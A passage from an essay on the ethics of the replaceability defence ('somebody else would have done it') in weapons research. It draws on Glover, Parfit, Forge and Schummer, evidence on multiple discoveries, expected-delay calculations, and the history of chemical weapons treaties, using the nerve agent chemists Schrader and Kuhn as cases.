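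Sometimes the side effects are too weak to justify refusing. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. George's situation is nearly the same. If the research would go on anyway, Glover thinks we should accept the "someone else will" argument. His last point, which he jokes about hiding at the end of the paper, is that when the argument succeeds it may be better not to say so publicly, because people are too ready to believe it applies to them.

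Kuhn does badly by this test. His vitamin research was a better use of his time, and he was prominent enough for colleagues to notice a refusal, although he could hardly have explained it publicly in wartime Germany. Schrader's standing was much lower, and a company chemist who quietly asked for other work would have inspired few people. His best argument for refusing would have been that he could work on insecticides instead, but even that is awkward because the ones he did develop killed so many people.

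### The Solzhenitsyn principle

Many people would say that this calculation misses the point because some things should never be done. Glover doubts that anybody can draw up a sensible list of absolute prohibitions, since it would have to range from weapons research to failing to vote, and nobody has explained how to decide what belongs on it.

Glover gives more attention to a middle position, which he names after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who follows the Solzhenitsyn principle agrees that consequences make an outcome bad, but refuses to be the one who brings it about. Glover treats Williams's argument as a defence of something similar.

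Glover objects that the principle puts a high value on keeping one's own hands clean, though other people may suffer for it. In Jim's case, nineteen people would die who could have been saved. The principle also depends on the disputed idea that doing harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm. And he suspects that we confuse judging people with judging acts. We admire Solzhenitsyn's courage and so assume that his rule must be right. If Jim said, "I just can't do it", we would see a good trait that had too much power over him. If he said that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was preserving his integrity, we would be less impressed. Glover recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by the onion she gave away in her one good deed. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is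 hers, and it breaks.

These objections are strong against Jim, but they do not apply to a chemist who is replaceable. If the same weapon will appear at the same time whether or not the chemist takes part, refusing leaves the weapon's victims no worse off and harms only the chemist and perhaps the chemist's family. Glover's complaint about clean hands would have applied to Schrader only if his replacement had been worse. So the argument from no difference can show at most that Schrader was free to carry on after May 1937. It cannot show that he ought to have done so, because it is an equally good argument for stopping.

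### Two gunmen and one victim

M. J. Scott-Taggart replied to Glover's paper at the symposium where Glover presented it. Derek Parfit later developed Glover's examples in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit first agrees with the replaceability defence that it matters what would have happened anyway. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four rescuers, enough to save them all, have already volunteered. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people. If the five shared the credit equally, each would have saved twenty miners, which sounds better than ten. But the four would have saved all the miners anyway, so if the fifth person joins them, ten people die needlessly.

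Parfit counts only the benefits that would not have happened without a person's act. Someone who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm should save the arm if somebody else is certain to save the life. He treats harm the same way, which seems to clear a chemist of blame if someone else would certainly have done the same work.

Parfit then describes a case of overdetermination, in which X and Y shoot a third person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed, so each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we look only at the effects of each separate act, neither has done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all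 acted differently. Parfit notes that without the word "smallest", the group could include Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

Parfit's principle fits the handover of tabun surprisingly well. Histories disagree about whether Schrader or IG Farben told the army. Perhaps each would have done so without the other. If so, each could have said that keeping quiet was pointless. Under Parfit's principle that excuse fails, because together they gave the army a weapon it would not otherwise have had in 1937.

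The principle fits George less well, because both gunmen shoot, whereas George's rival does nothing if George takes the job. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks the victim into drinking poison, and Y kills him painlessly before it can work. The victim would have died anyway, but Parfit says that X and Y acted wrongly because together they harmed him. This is closer to the case of a chemist with a replacement, but X has already given the poison, while a willing substitute has not yet done anything. It takes a further argument to show that an actual contributor and a potential one form a group who do harm together.

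Kuhn is harder still, because no army used soman in the war. There was no harm for a set of acts to produce.

Parfit later withdrew the appeal to sets of acts, writing that "the mistake was mine" in *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a draft he marked as very rough. He now thought that blame depends on what people intended and what they had reason to believe. He gives the example of ten miners trapped in one of two shafts, with floodwater rising. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing a second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine either way. A rescuer who does not know where the miners are should close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly save all ten. People have to act on the evidence they have, and we should judge them on that basis.

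The draft gives a more detailed account of the two gunmen:

- If each shot without knowing about the other, both attempted murder and both are as guilty as an ordinary murderer.
- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong in making the agreement, because at that stage it made the other's shot more likely.
- If they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, we have to ask why they did it. They may have been obeying orders or wanted to spare each other the responsibility, and depending on the details they may still deserve blame.

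Parfit also argues that when many people together cause a harm, and one refusal cannot make things worse, even a slight chance that enough others will refuse is a reason to refuse too. This applies better to wartime chemists than to George, because a research programme needs many people. Any real harm from refusing weakens the argument, though, and in a dictatorship that harm could be severe.

On the view in the 1988 draft, Kuhn is no less guilty because soman came too late, since he could not have known in 1944 when the war would end or what the army would do with his results. Parfit thinks that two people who attempt similar murders are equally guilty even if one fails by luck. His claim is about what people would deserve if anyone deserved punishment, and he did not believe that anyone did. The view also clarifies Schrader's position, since he had much less reason to expect a weapon in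 early 1937 than after the demonstration in Berlin.

### Complicity

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it, whether or not anyone needed the contribution. Under a theory of complicity, a person's responsibility can depend on what they did, how it was connected to the wrong, and what they knew or wanted. The theory does not have to appeal to a group of people who together made the difference, as Parfit did in 1984.

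Writers disagree about which of these matters most. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), argues that Parfit's examples do not show that merely belonging to a group counts. Each gunman's act is causally connected to a particular death, even though the death would have happened anyway, and Petersson thinks consequentialists can accept that this connection may make the act wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a chapter that also argues against Parfit, suggests instead that people's intentions help determine whether an act that makes no difference is permissible, and how far others may punish them or make them pay compensation.

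Schrader and Kuhn compare differently depending on whether they are judged by causal connection or by intention. Judged by causal connection, Schrader is involved in what happened at Dyhernfurth, because the prisoners filled shells with a compound he discovered. That is true even if the army chemists would have managed without him after 1937. Judged by intention, he looks better, because as far as anyone knows he wanted to find insecticides and his employer wanted to sell them. Kuhn's work had no causal connection to the deaths of those prisoners, but he looks worse judged by intention, because he knowingly helped a programme that had only a military purpose.

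Much of what Schrader did was his job, which complicates the question of his responsibility. In his 2008 book *The Responsible Scientist*, John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argues that acting in a role for a company mitigates blame "to a degree", but that the person chose the role more or less freely and so keeps some responsibility. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, in a review also titled *The Responsible Scientist*, report that he found little of this corporate kind of responsibility among research groups, which usually have no formal way of making decisions as a group. Responsibility there is shared, and the decisions belong to each member.

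Complicity explains well why we blame people afterwards, but it is a poor guide to what they should do if avoiding it always takes priority. Jim would certainly be complicit in a killing if he shot one captive, yet Williams thinks he probably should. Avoiding complicity is a strong reason against an act, but saving enough people can outweigh it. Otherwise, Jim would have to let the other nineteen die to avoid complicity.

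### Giving others the means

Philosophers who write about weapons research have mostly criticized the excuse. Jesper Ryberg's chapter "Ethics and Military Research" (2003) examines and rejects positions that absolve scientists of responsibility for military research. The Online Ethics Center, a resource for teaching ethics to scientists and engineers, recommends the chapter as an introduction to the subject.

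Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) begins with Mikhail Kalashnikov, the inventor of the AK-47 rifle, who told *The Times* in 2006 that it upset him to see his guns kill peaceful people, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had designed the rifle to protect his country. Forge replies that a weapons researcher produces a design, and designs do not wear out. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult that Archimedes' side used at Syracuse in 212 BCE. A scientist may have a good reason to design a weapon, but the design will still be available later to people with bad reasons.

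Forge adds what he calls the means principle to answer researchers who might say that nobody gets hurt in the laboratory. The principle holds that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people unless the harm is justified. This rules out the replaceability defence, because the principle applies whether or not someone else would have provided the means. A hardware shop that sells a knife to someone who has announced a murder breaks the principle even if the buyer could have got one next door.

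By this rule, Schrader did nothing wrong in making tabun, because he was looking for an insecticide. He did wrong when he passed sarin on after seeing what the army wanted, because there was no prospect of a justified use for a German nerve agent in 1938. Kuhn also broke the rule, unless his work was purely medical. Forge denies that any weapon is defensive by nature, because a shield against missiles also helps an attacker who expects retaliation. The same reasoning applies to Kuhn's research, since a treatment for nerve agent poisoning could help an army protect its own men while it used the gas.

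Forge judges earlier scientists leniently. He says that in 1935 or 1946 it was not yet clear how far work done for one purpose would serve another, and that the atomic bomb taught everyone this. That is too generous to German chemists, who had seen their own industry's peacetime products turned into weapons in the First World War. Forge advises scientists to work on weapons only under an immediate threat and to keep the patents so that they can withdraw permission afterwards, but he admits that this may be utopian. IG Farben's experience supports that doubt, because the government made the tabun patent secret. Forge has since argued that weapons research is wrong and can never be justified, though he accepts that states may defend themselves.

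Forge's 2008 book extends the argument to uses that scientists should have foreseen. He argues that scientists cannot claim their results are always unpredictable, because they have to describe future applications to get a patent. IG Farben's patent applications show that the firm thought carefully about uses, but they are evidence that it foresaw pest control, not military use. The two reviewers doubt that Forge's picture of a lone scientist weighing outcomes matches real laboratories, where superiors set goals, hide information and control money. This is a fair criticism of any verdict that treats Schrader as a free agent, but it is less of a problem for a verdict on Kuhn, who ran the institute.

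### Schummer's thief

The philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer rejects the defence most bluntly. In *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (2018), he goes through thirteen standard excuses and finds them all worthless. Against "somebody else would have done it", he imagines a passer-by who takes money from the hand of an unconscious man in the street, thinking that somebody else will if he does not. Schummer argues that no court would accept this excuse, because pointing to other possible criminals does not make anyone less responsible for a crime.

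This is convincing as a point about guilt. The thief would still owe the man his money if ten other thieves had been waiting round the corner, so being replaceable doesn't cancel his guilt.

But a court asks whether the accused has committed a crime, which is a different question from the one facing someone who is still deciding what to do. If the passer-by knows a thief is coming, takes the money and gives it back when the man wakes up, the thief is the whole reason for taking it. If the thief would also beat the man, it may be better for someone gentler to rob him first, though the gentler thief would still have to repay the money. What others will do can matter a great deal to what one should do, and Schummer's example does not show otherwise.

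The comparison also assumes that the act is wrong. Everybody agrees that taking the money is theft, but whether a line of research is wrong may be the point in dispute. Schrader's research in his first years at IG Farben was not wrong. Schummer says that IG Farben's chemists were "allegedly" looking for insecticides, but there is good evidence that they really were. The comparison is much closer for research that is already openly weapons work, like Kuhn's.

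Schummer's other main argument has a similar gap. He says weapons research is wrong on every major ethical theory, including utilitarianism, because weapons always spread and every later use is a consequence of the original research. A utilitarian would compare the world with the research and the world without it. If a rival was about to find the same weapon, most of the later uses would happen in both worlds. Schummer therefore needs to show that the researcher was not replaceable to claim utilitarian support. His argument from Immanuel Kant avoids this problem. Kant asked whether we could want everyone to follow the rule we are acting on, and hardly anyone could want a rule that permits everyone to develop chemical weapons.

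He is also sceptical about compulsion, and says there is no reported modern case of forced research. That may be too sweeping, but it fits Schrader's discovery of sarin, which no decree required.

### The best case for the defence

The most persuasive form of the defence gives up the claim that replaceability removes guilt, and says that in some circumstances taking the job is the right choice. The older chemist puts this case to George. It needs several things to be true together:

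1. The work will go ahead whatever this person decides.
2. The likely replacement would do more harm.
3. The person who takes the job will actually hold back, and can do so without anyone finding out.
4. No more useful work is available.
5. The example set by accepting will not draw others in.

When all these conditions hold, Glover would let George accept the job, and Parfit's account of harm would support this. Williams would answer that George may still refuse. These views are compatible if George may take the job but is not obliged to, which seems the most reasonable answer. On this view, George does not have to sacrifice his convictions, and he is not a criminal if, in poor health and short of money, he takes the job and works slowly.

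A defender can also say that critics forget the victims. If a less scrupulous chemist will have a worse weapon ready sooner, people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean are putting their own comfort ahead of strangers' lives. Jim's case troubles most people because of this argument, which is more than an excuse for greed. It sometimes justifies staying in a bad organisation, provided the person really uses the position to prevent harm.

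That condition is hard to meet. The person who benefits from accepting usually also judges whether the rival is worse, and can easily find reasons to think so. Working slowly on purpose, as Glover saw, requires years of deceit. "Worse" can also mean two things. George's rival is worse because he is keener, but a replacement may also be worse at chemistry, which in a weapons laboratory would be better for everyone else. A brilliant chemist with mild scruples may do more harm than a dull enthusiast. This counts especially against Kuhn, since a Nobel laureate's replacement would probably have achieved less.

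Neither man's record fits the best case. The histories mention no keener chemist waiting for Schrader's job or Kuhn's, and none describes either man working slowly. Schrader also had an opportunity that George's older friend could only have hoped for, because nobody in the army knew sarin existed when he found it. Someone who had stayed in the work to keep a worse person from doing it could have tried to record the compound as another failed insecticide. Instead, it went to the army's laboratory at Spandau.

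## How much difference one scientist makes

The guess that nerve agents would have come five to fifteen years later without Schrader is based on a single case in which he had very few rivals, so it helps to know how often scientists in general duplicate each other's work.

### Merton's multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had collected more than 260, of which 179 had exactly two discoverers.

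An essay on Merton's work, *Classics in Historiography of Science*, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those with only one known discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many findings unpublished, which others later discovered without knowing of his work. Merton still thought that talent mattered. In his view, others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but it would take a considerable number of lesser scientists to do so. By that reasoning, one ordinary chemist could not have replaced Richard Kuhn.

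Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about calling discoveries inevitable. Historians know who made a discovery but seldom how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they cannot say how many people, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely by a given date. Merton warned funders that if they gave only one grant for each problem, to avoid "wasteful duplication", some discoveries might never be made. By the same reasoning, a scientist's refusal to work on a problem matters more when fewer others are working on it, and very few chemists were studying organophosphates as poisons in 1936.

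### Chance and the missing cases

In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation of the lists. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching up at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples would have nobody reaching for them, 368 would have one person, 184 two, 61 three and 15 four. Merton's list is close to this, with 179 discoveries that had two discoverers, 51 that had three and 17 that had four.

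The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the idea on both lists. In *Abstracts 1-199*, he reports that the Poisson distribution, the statistical pattern behind the apples, predicts almost all the variation in how many discoverers each discovery had. In 1979 he compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, ahead of the idea that discoveries are "in the air" at a particular time.

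The apples nobody picked stand for discoveries that nobody made, and Simonton concluded that there must be a great many of them. The model also gives a rough estimate of how replaceable a scientist is, since somebody who has picked an apple has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the other 999 people reached for it too. But that figure assumes an average of one person per apple, which Price inferred only from discoveries that people made more than once. Simonton thinks the lists of these discoveries leave out many, particularly those with few discoverers. If the missing ones are mostly pairs, the true average is lower, and so is the chance that someone else also made a given scientist's discovery.

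Another weakness of the lists is that somebody must decide when two findings are the same. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies to argue that separate teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published on the patent law site IPWatchdog, replies that none of the examples it checked was nearly simultaneous, including Lemley's main one, Thomas Edison.

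Whether the nerve agents count as a multiple discovery depends on how the discovery is described. Poisonous organophosphates clearly qualify, since chemists in Paris, Berlin and elsewhere made them over some eighty years. If the discovery is an organophosphate that an army would want as a weapon, Schrader was the only discoverer until at least 1944. The defence has to work for the narrower description, because the harm came from a particular weapon and not from a family of chemicals.

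Lemley concedes that the few inventions made only once often come from accident or error rather than a deliberate search. British intelligence called the discovery of the nerve gases a matter of chance. If that was even partly right, it is a reason to think another scientist would have taken a long time to find them.

### How often scientists duplicate each other

A list of famous independent discoveries cannot show how common they are, because nobody keeps a matching list of discoveries made only once. Several researchers have tried to count duplicate discoveries across whole fields. The economist Matt Clancy brings their results together in *How common is independent discovery?*

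In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians. About 63 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, which gives a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project.

Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit finished structures in a database that keeps them confidential until publication. These deposits let Hill and Stein find teams that had worked on the same protein at the same time, including teams about to be beaten to publication. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

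The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office had to settle disputes over who invented first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every one was a true case of double invention, they would make up about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

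To apply these figures to a scientist who gives up a project, Clancy supposes a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish the result. The chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years is then 54 to 67 per cent. On these assumptions, "somebody else would have done it within twenty years" is more likely false than true for an ordinary piece of research.

More people pursue important work, so someone else is more likely to make the same discovery. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins drew nearly fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important result has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

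Clancy thinks the discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The first nerve agents were like this. Armies badly wanted better gases but had no reason to look among insecticides, and insecticide makers had no use for a compound that killed farmers. After 1945 everybody knew where to look, so for the V agents a reasonable estimate is at least a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else would have discovered them.

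These counts also err in the other direction, because scientists who read that somebody has solved their problem usually stop working on it. A second discovery that was a year away then never appears in the data. War and secrecy allow a partial check, because they stop the news from travelling. After 1914, the share of citations that scientists on each side of the First World War gave to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent from its pre-war level, and the two sides' paper titles grew steadily less alike until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

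Isolated groups of scientists apparently do not make the same discoveries in the same order. This is evidence against the strongest form of Merton's hypothesis, though it shows what scientists chose to work on rather than what they could have found.

### When a leading scientist dies

A scientist's death comes closer than any list to showing what happens when one person is missing. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, comparing them with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived.

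After a scientist died, their collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate share of their papers became highly cited. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), an earlier paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, studied 112 leading scientists who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

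So other people fill the gap, but they do different work. This supports the replaceability defence's claim that research goes on without any one person, but weakens its claim that the results would have been the same. A subfield can thrive after a scientist's death and still never produce the discovery that scientist would have made next. The study also covers famous biologists in open universities, whose circumstances were very different from those of a 33-year-old company chemist in Nazi Germany.

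### Koepsell's five years

In *On Genies and Bottles*, the philosopher David Koepsell (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a scientist who wakes up with an idea for doubling the power of a hydrogen bomb. The idea has no peaceful use. Others will eventually find it, but they are "perhaps at best 5 years off". Koepsell asks whether the scientist should pursue it.

Koepsell uses the term "eventual" fallacy for the common argument that any research is acceptable now because somebody will discover everything given enough time. He objects that this would justify any research, however deadly. The related argument that well-meaning people should make a discovery first assumes that they do mean well, that others would otherwise succeed, and that the first group can keep control of what it finds.

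He uses smallpox to show how the argument can reinforce itself. Doctors had wiped out the disease in nature by 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept samples. Scientists later justified experiments on the virus partly by the risk that terrorists might obtain it, a risk that existed largely because governments had not destroyed the stocks.

Koepsell proposes a rule in place of the fallacy. A scientist scores the research out of 100 for its risk, for the likelihood that others will independently find and use the result, and for the benefit of investigating now. The work is defensible only if likelihood plus benefit exceeds risk. Koepsell gives ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, 99 for likelihood, 0 for benefit and 100 for risk, so under his rule nobody should pursue it. He gives present-day smallpox research 70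 for likelihood, 10 for benefit and 90 for risk, so it fails too.

The rule is an improvement in that it makes people state how likely rivals are to do the same work. But adding that likelihood to the benefit treats other people's probable wrongdoing as if it were a good result of one's own work. A poison with a risk of 90, a likelihood of 95 and no benefit would pass. The likelihood score also depends on how far ahead the scientist looks. Koepsell admits that it rises to 100 on a long enough timeline, and then the rule permits almost anything, which is the fallacy he set out to refute. The rule also doesn't account for delay, although his bomb example depends on a delay of five years.

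### Putting the delay into the calculation

Thomas Douglas's expected-value approach, used in the flu virus example, can account for the delay. It treats a scientist with rivals as "replacing one gamble with another", and both gambles can include when the result arrives.

The calculation can be very short if the scientist cares mainly about how long a result will exist. Let *L* be the number of years ahead worth considering, perhaps until the result would be obsolete. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else gets the result within those *L* years, and *T* their average delay if they do. If others would have succeeded, going first adds *T* years of the result's existence. If they would not, it adds all *L* years. The average addition is therefore

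*qT* + (1 − *q*)*L* years.

Suppose that *q* is 0.9, *T* is 5 and *L* is 50. The 90 per cent chance that rivals would have done the work contributes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years, and the 10 per cent chance that nobody would have done it contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5 years. The expected difference is 9.5 years, more than half of it from the less likely case. A chemist who is 90 per cent sure that rivals are five years behind, and says "I brought it forward by five years", therefore understates the expected difference by nearly half.

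The net harm of going first is the yearly harm minus the yearly benefit, multiplied by the number of years by which the discovery comes earlier. If a discovery would kill 300 people a year and save 100, and going first brings it forward by 9.5 years on average, the result is an average of 200 × 9.5 = 1,900 net deaths. If the discovery would save more people than it killed, going first does good, but replaceability reduces that good in the same proportion as it reduces harm.

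Clancy's annual chances of rediscovery can supply *q* and *T*:

| Case, with *L* at 50 years | *q* | *T* in years | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals probably five years behind, possibly none at all | 0.9 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary result, 2.5 per cent chance a year | 0.72 | 20 | about 28 |
| Important result, 10 per cent chance a year | 0.995 | 9 | about 9 |

The important result and the invented example add almost the same number of years, but for different reasons. When somebody is almost certain to find an important result, nearly all the added years are ordinary delay, and extending *L* to a century barely changes the total. In the invented example, extending *L* to a century raises the total from 9.5 to 14.5 years. People who use the defence therefore need to say how sure they are that anybody else would have done the work, as well as how close the nearest rival was.

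Thomas Douglas discusses the objections that scientists seldom have good evidence for their probabilities and that lives do not capture everything that matters. He suggests treating the answer as an imperfect indicator, which other considerations may override. Some people also think it right to avoid a large risk even when an equal chance of good balances it. They would give extra weight to the possibility that the weapon would otherwise never have existed. Others hold that a scientist is less responsible for harm that somebody else chooses to do, or that the scientist foresaw but did not intend. Douglas notes that a calculation can include such views by giving those harms a lower weight, which would at least force people to say how much lower.

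### Who gets it first, and what the others do

The formula counts the extra years a compound exists but doesn't account for who has it. If a British laboratory had found tabun in 1936 and a German one five years later, the formula would give the same result as if the order had been reversed. During a war, which side gets the compound first can matter more than the length of the delay.

It also treats *q* and *T* as fixed, although going first usually changes them. A publication may lead rivals to give up, or may show them where to look, as the postwar papers from Schrader's group did for several insecticide firms. Competition can also speed people up. Merton cites a survey in which leading American scientists named rivalry as their strongest motive after curiosity. Koepsell holds that scientists have a duty not to spread knowledge that makes others more likely to make dangerous discoveries,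 unless the benefits are compelling. Secrecy lengthens *T* but gives one owner a monopoly.

The formula also assumes that if a scientist declines a post, somebody else will fill it. But an expanding laboratory may have room for every competent chemist it can find, as the German gas programme probably did after 1933. In that case a recruit adds to the staff without displacing anybody, and the work goes faster.

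When there is only one post, the replacement's other options matter too. MacAskill makes this kind of comparison in his work on careers, where he argues that some people can do more good by taking a highly paid job and giving away much of the salary than by working for a charity. The charity could probably have hired somebody nearly as good, whereas the next person in the highly paid job would probably have given away much less. The comparison therefore has to include what both people do outside the job.

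For a weapons chemist, the same reasoning can support either accepting or refusing the job. If George accepts, his rival has to work somewhere else. The rival may end up in fertiliser research, which slightly favours accepting, or in another weapons laboratory, which cancels the benefit George hoped for. George also gives up whatever useful work he would have found. Glover counted the scientist's lost opportunity among the side effects of accepting, and a full calculation would include the displaced rival's work too.

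### Judging one's own replaceability

The person who estimates *q* often wants it to be high. Thomas Douglas lists several biases that could distort an estimate, including a self-serving tendency to exaggerate effects on oneself and a tendency to underrate harms to large numbers of people.

Scientists also have a motive to underestimate their replaceability. Merton collected many bitter disputes in which discoverers insisted they had been first, and found that even those with a reputation for indifference joined in. Harvey Cushing wrote that the surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to priority, but a book that quotes this remark also prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work by about six years. A chemist may therefore describe the same discovery as a unique achievement when applying for a prize and as one anybody would have made when facing blame, which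 makes such descriptions weak evidence of how replaceable the chemist was.

Experts can also misjudge what others know. If Otto Ambros's testimony is true, he was wrong about whether the Allies knew of tabun, although few people in Germany knew more about the nerve agent than he did.

Writing the numbers down may help because other people can then challenge them. Douglas suggests that a committee of scientific, health and security experts might make the assessment more efficiently than individual scientists could. That works only if the committee wants to prevent the harm. In Germany in 1937, the experts with the authority to assess tabun worked in the army's weapons office.

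### From 1936 to 1944

Schrader first made tabun in December 1936. The earliest proposed date for a nerve agent made without his help is 1944, for Kabachnik's sarin, but both the date and Kabachnik's independence are doubtful. If Kabachnik did work independently, and would have made sarin in any case, then *q* is 1, *T* is about 8, and Schrader's work brought nerve agents forward by about eight years.

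A more cautious estimate might assume a 50 per cent chance that somebody else would have found a nerve agent by 1944, a 40 per cent chance that it would have taken about fifteen years, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody would have managed it within fifty. These numbers are guesses. The expected delay is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.1 × 50 = 15 years, and a third of it comes from the least likely case.

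Multiplying those years by an average yearly harm would be a mistake, because the harm varied so much from year to year. For the prisoners who died of tabun poisoning at Dyhernfurth, a delay of eight years would have made the same difference as a delay of fifteen, because either would have kept the factory from opening before the war ended.

The length of the delay hardly matters for later victims either. Iraq used nerve agents against Iran from 1984, and would have had them whether the first discovery came in 1936, 1944 or 1951. On the guesses above, Schrader's discovery made a difference to those attacks only in the 10 per cent case, in which nobody else would have found a nerve agent by then. A fifty-year horizon starting in 1936 also leaves out Halabja, the Tokyo subway and Ghouta, which all came after 1986. A longer horizon would include them, but with a weight of at most 10 per cent.

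## Treaties, codes and publication decisions, 1968–2026

Governments, funders and professional bodies can answer the claim that "somebody else would have done it" by reducing the number of other scientists willing to do the work, which a scientist deciding alone cannot do.

Suppose that 20 other laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making a dangerous discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Thomas Douglas's hypothetical flu project causes 2,500 deaths on average if nobody else could do it, so a scientist who went ahead in these conditions would add only about 300 expected deaths. If an agreement persuades 15 of the laboratories to leave the field and makes the other five more careful, with a 2 per cent chance each, the chance that another laboratory makes the discovery falls to about 10 per cent, and going ahead adds about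 2,260 expected deaths. Each laboratory that joins makes the others' restraint more useful. Real laboratories copy one another and compete, so these figures are only illustrative, but having fewer and more cautious rivals still weakens the defence.

### The debate of 1968

In 1968 scientists in Britain and the United States were arguing publicly about whether their governments should keep chemical and biological weapons. In *Preventing CBW*, a chapter on chemical and biological warfare, the British immunologist John Humphrey and the American molecular biologist Matthew Meselson argued for giving up these weapons. Each wrote half of the chapter.

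Humphrey thought the moral problem facing a weapons scientist was personal, and much the same for a chemist as for an engineer designing a bomb sight. He wanted states to renounce the weapons together, which would mean no secret research by governments or industry on possible agents. He wanted this done soon, because no country had yet invested so much in these weapons that losing them would feel dangerous.

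Insecticides complicated the plan because toxicologists had to study organophosphates, and develop antidotes and protective clothing, to protect the people who made and sprayed them. Humphrey thought that weapons work differed because it involved a deliberate, secret search for ways to make compounds more poisonous to people, and the making and stockpiling of munitions. Inspectors would struggle to tell an insecticide factory from a nerve agent factory, since they would look much the same. He proposed that Porton Down publish all its new work for a trial period of at least five years. Porton said that its research was defensive, but Humphrey pointed out that this meant less if its American allies were doing the offensive research and sharing the results.

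Meselson was more concerned with smaller countries. Copying a weapon is much easier than developing one, so he expected the great powers to lead the way "unless they deliberately refrain from doing so". This is a good reply to a leading power that says others will develop a weapon anyway, because that power may be supplying the design the others will copy. Several other countries took up the V agents after Britain shared its discovery with its allies, which supports his argument.

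The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, after Meselson had lobbied the Nixon administration. In 1972 states agreed a convention that banned developing or stockpiling them but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme. *Dual-use decision making* (Evans 2015) describes the programme's network as including civilian and military laboratories, factories and the intelligence services. Soviet biologists who said that somebody else would do the work were right, because their own government was hiring other people to do it. A ban that members can break undetected may stop only those who intend to comply.

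### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its 193 members promise not to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has an inspectorate, the OPCW.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the general purpose criterion, which counts all toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include farming, industry, medicine, research and protection against poisons. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the purpose its owner claims, so inspectors can check more than intentions. For example, testing gas masks does not require thousands of tons of a nerve agent.

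A simple list of banned poisons would not have worked. Banning every dangerous organophosphate would have outlawed products that farmers used all over the world, while exempting everything with a farming use would have let a government fill shells with amiton and call it an insecticide. No list could have named tabun before it was discovered in 1936. Because the criterion depends on purpose, it covers poisons that nobody has discovered yet. It also covers chlorine, which industry uses in enormous quantities and which Syrian forces used as a weapon.

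The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and the other two cover those with more peaceful uses.

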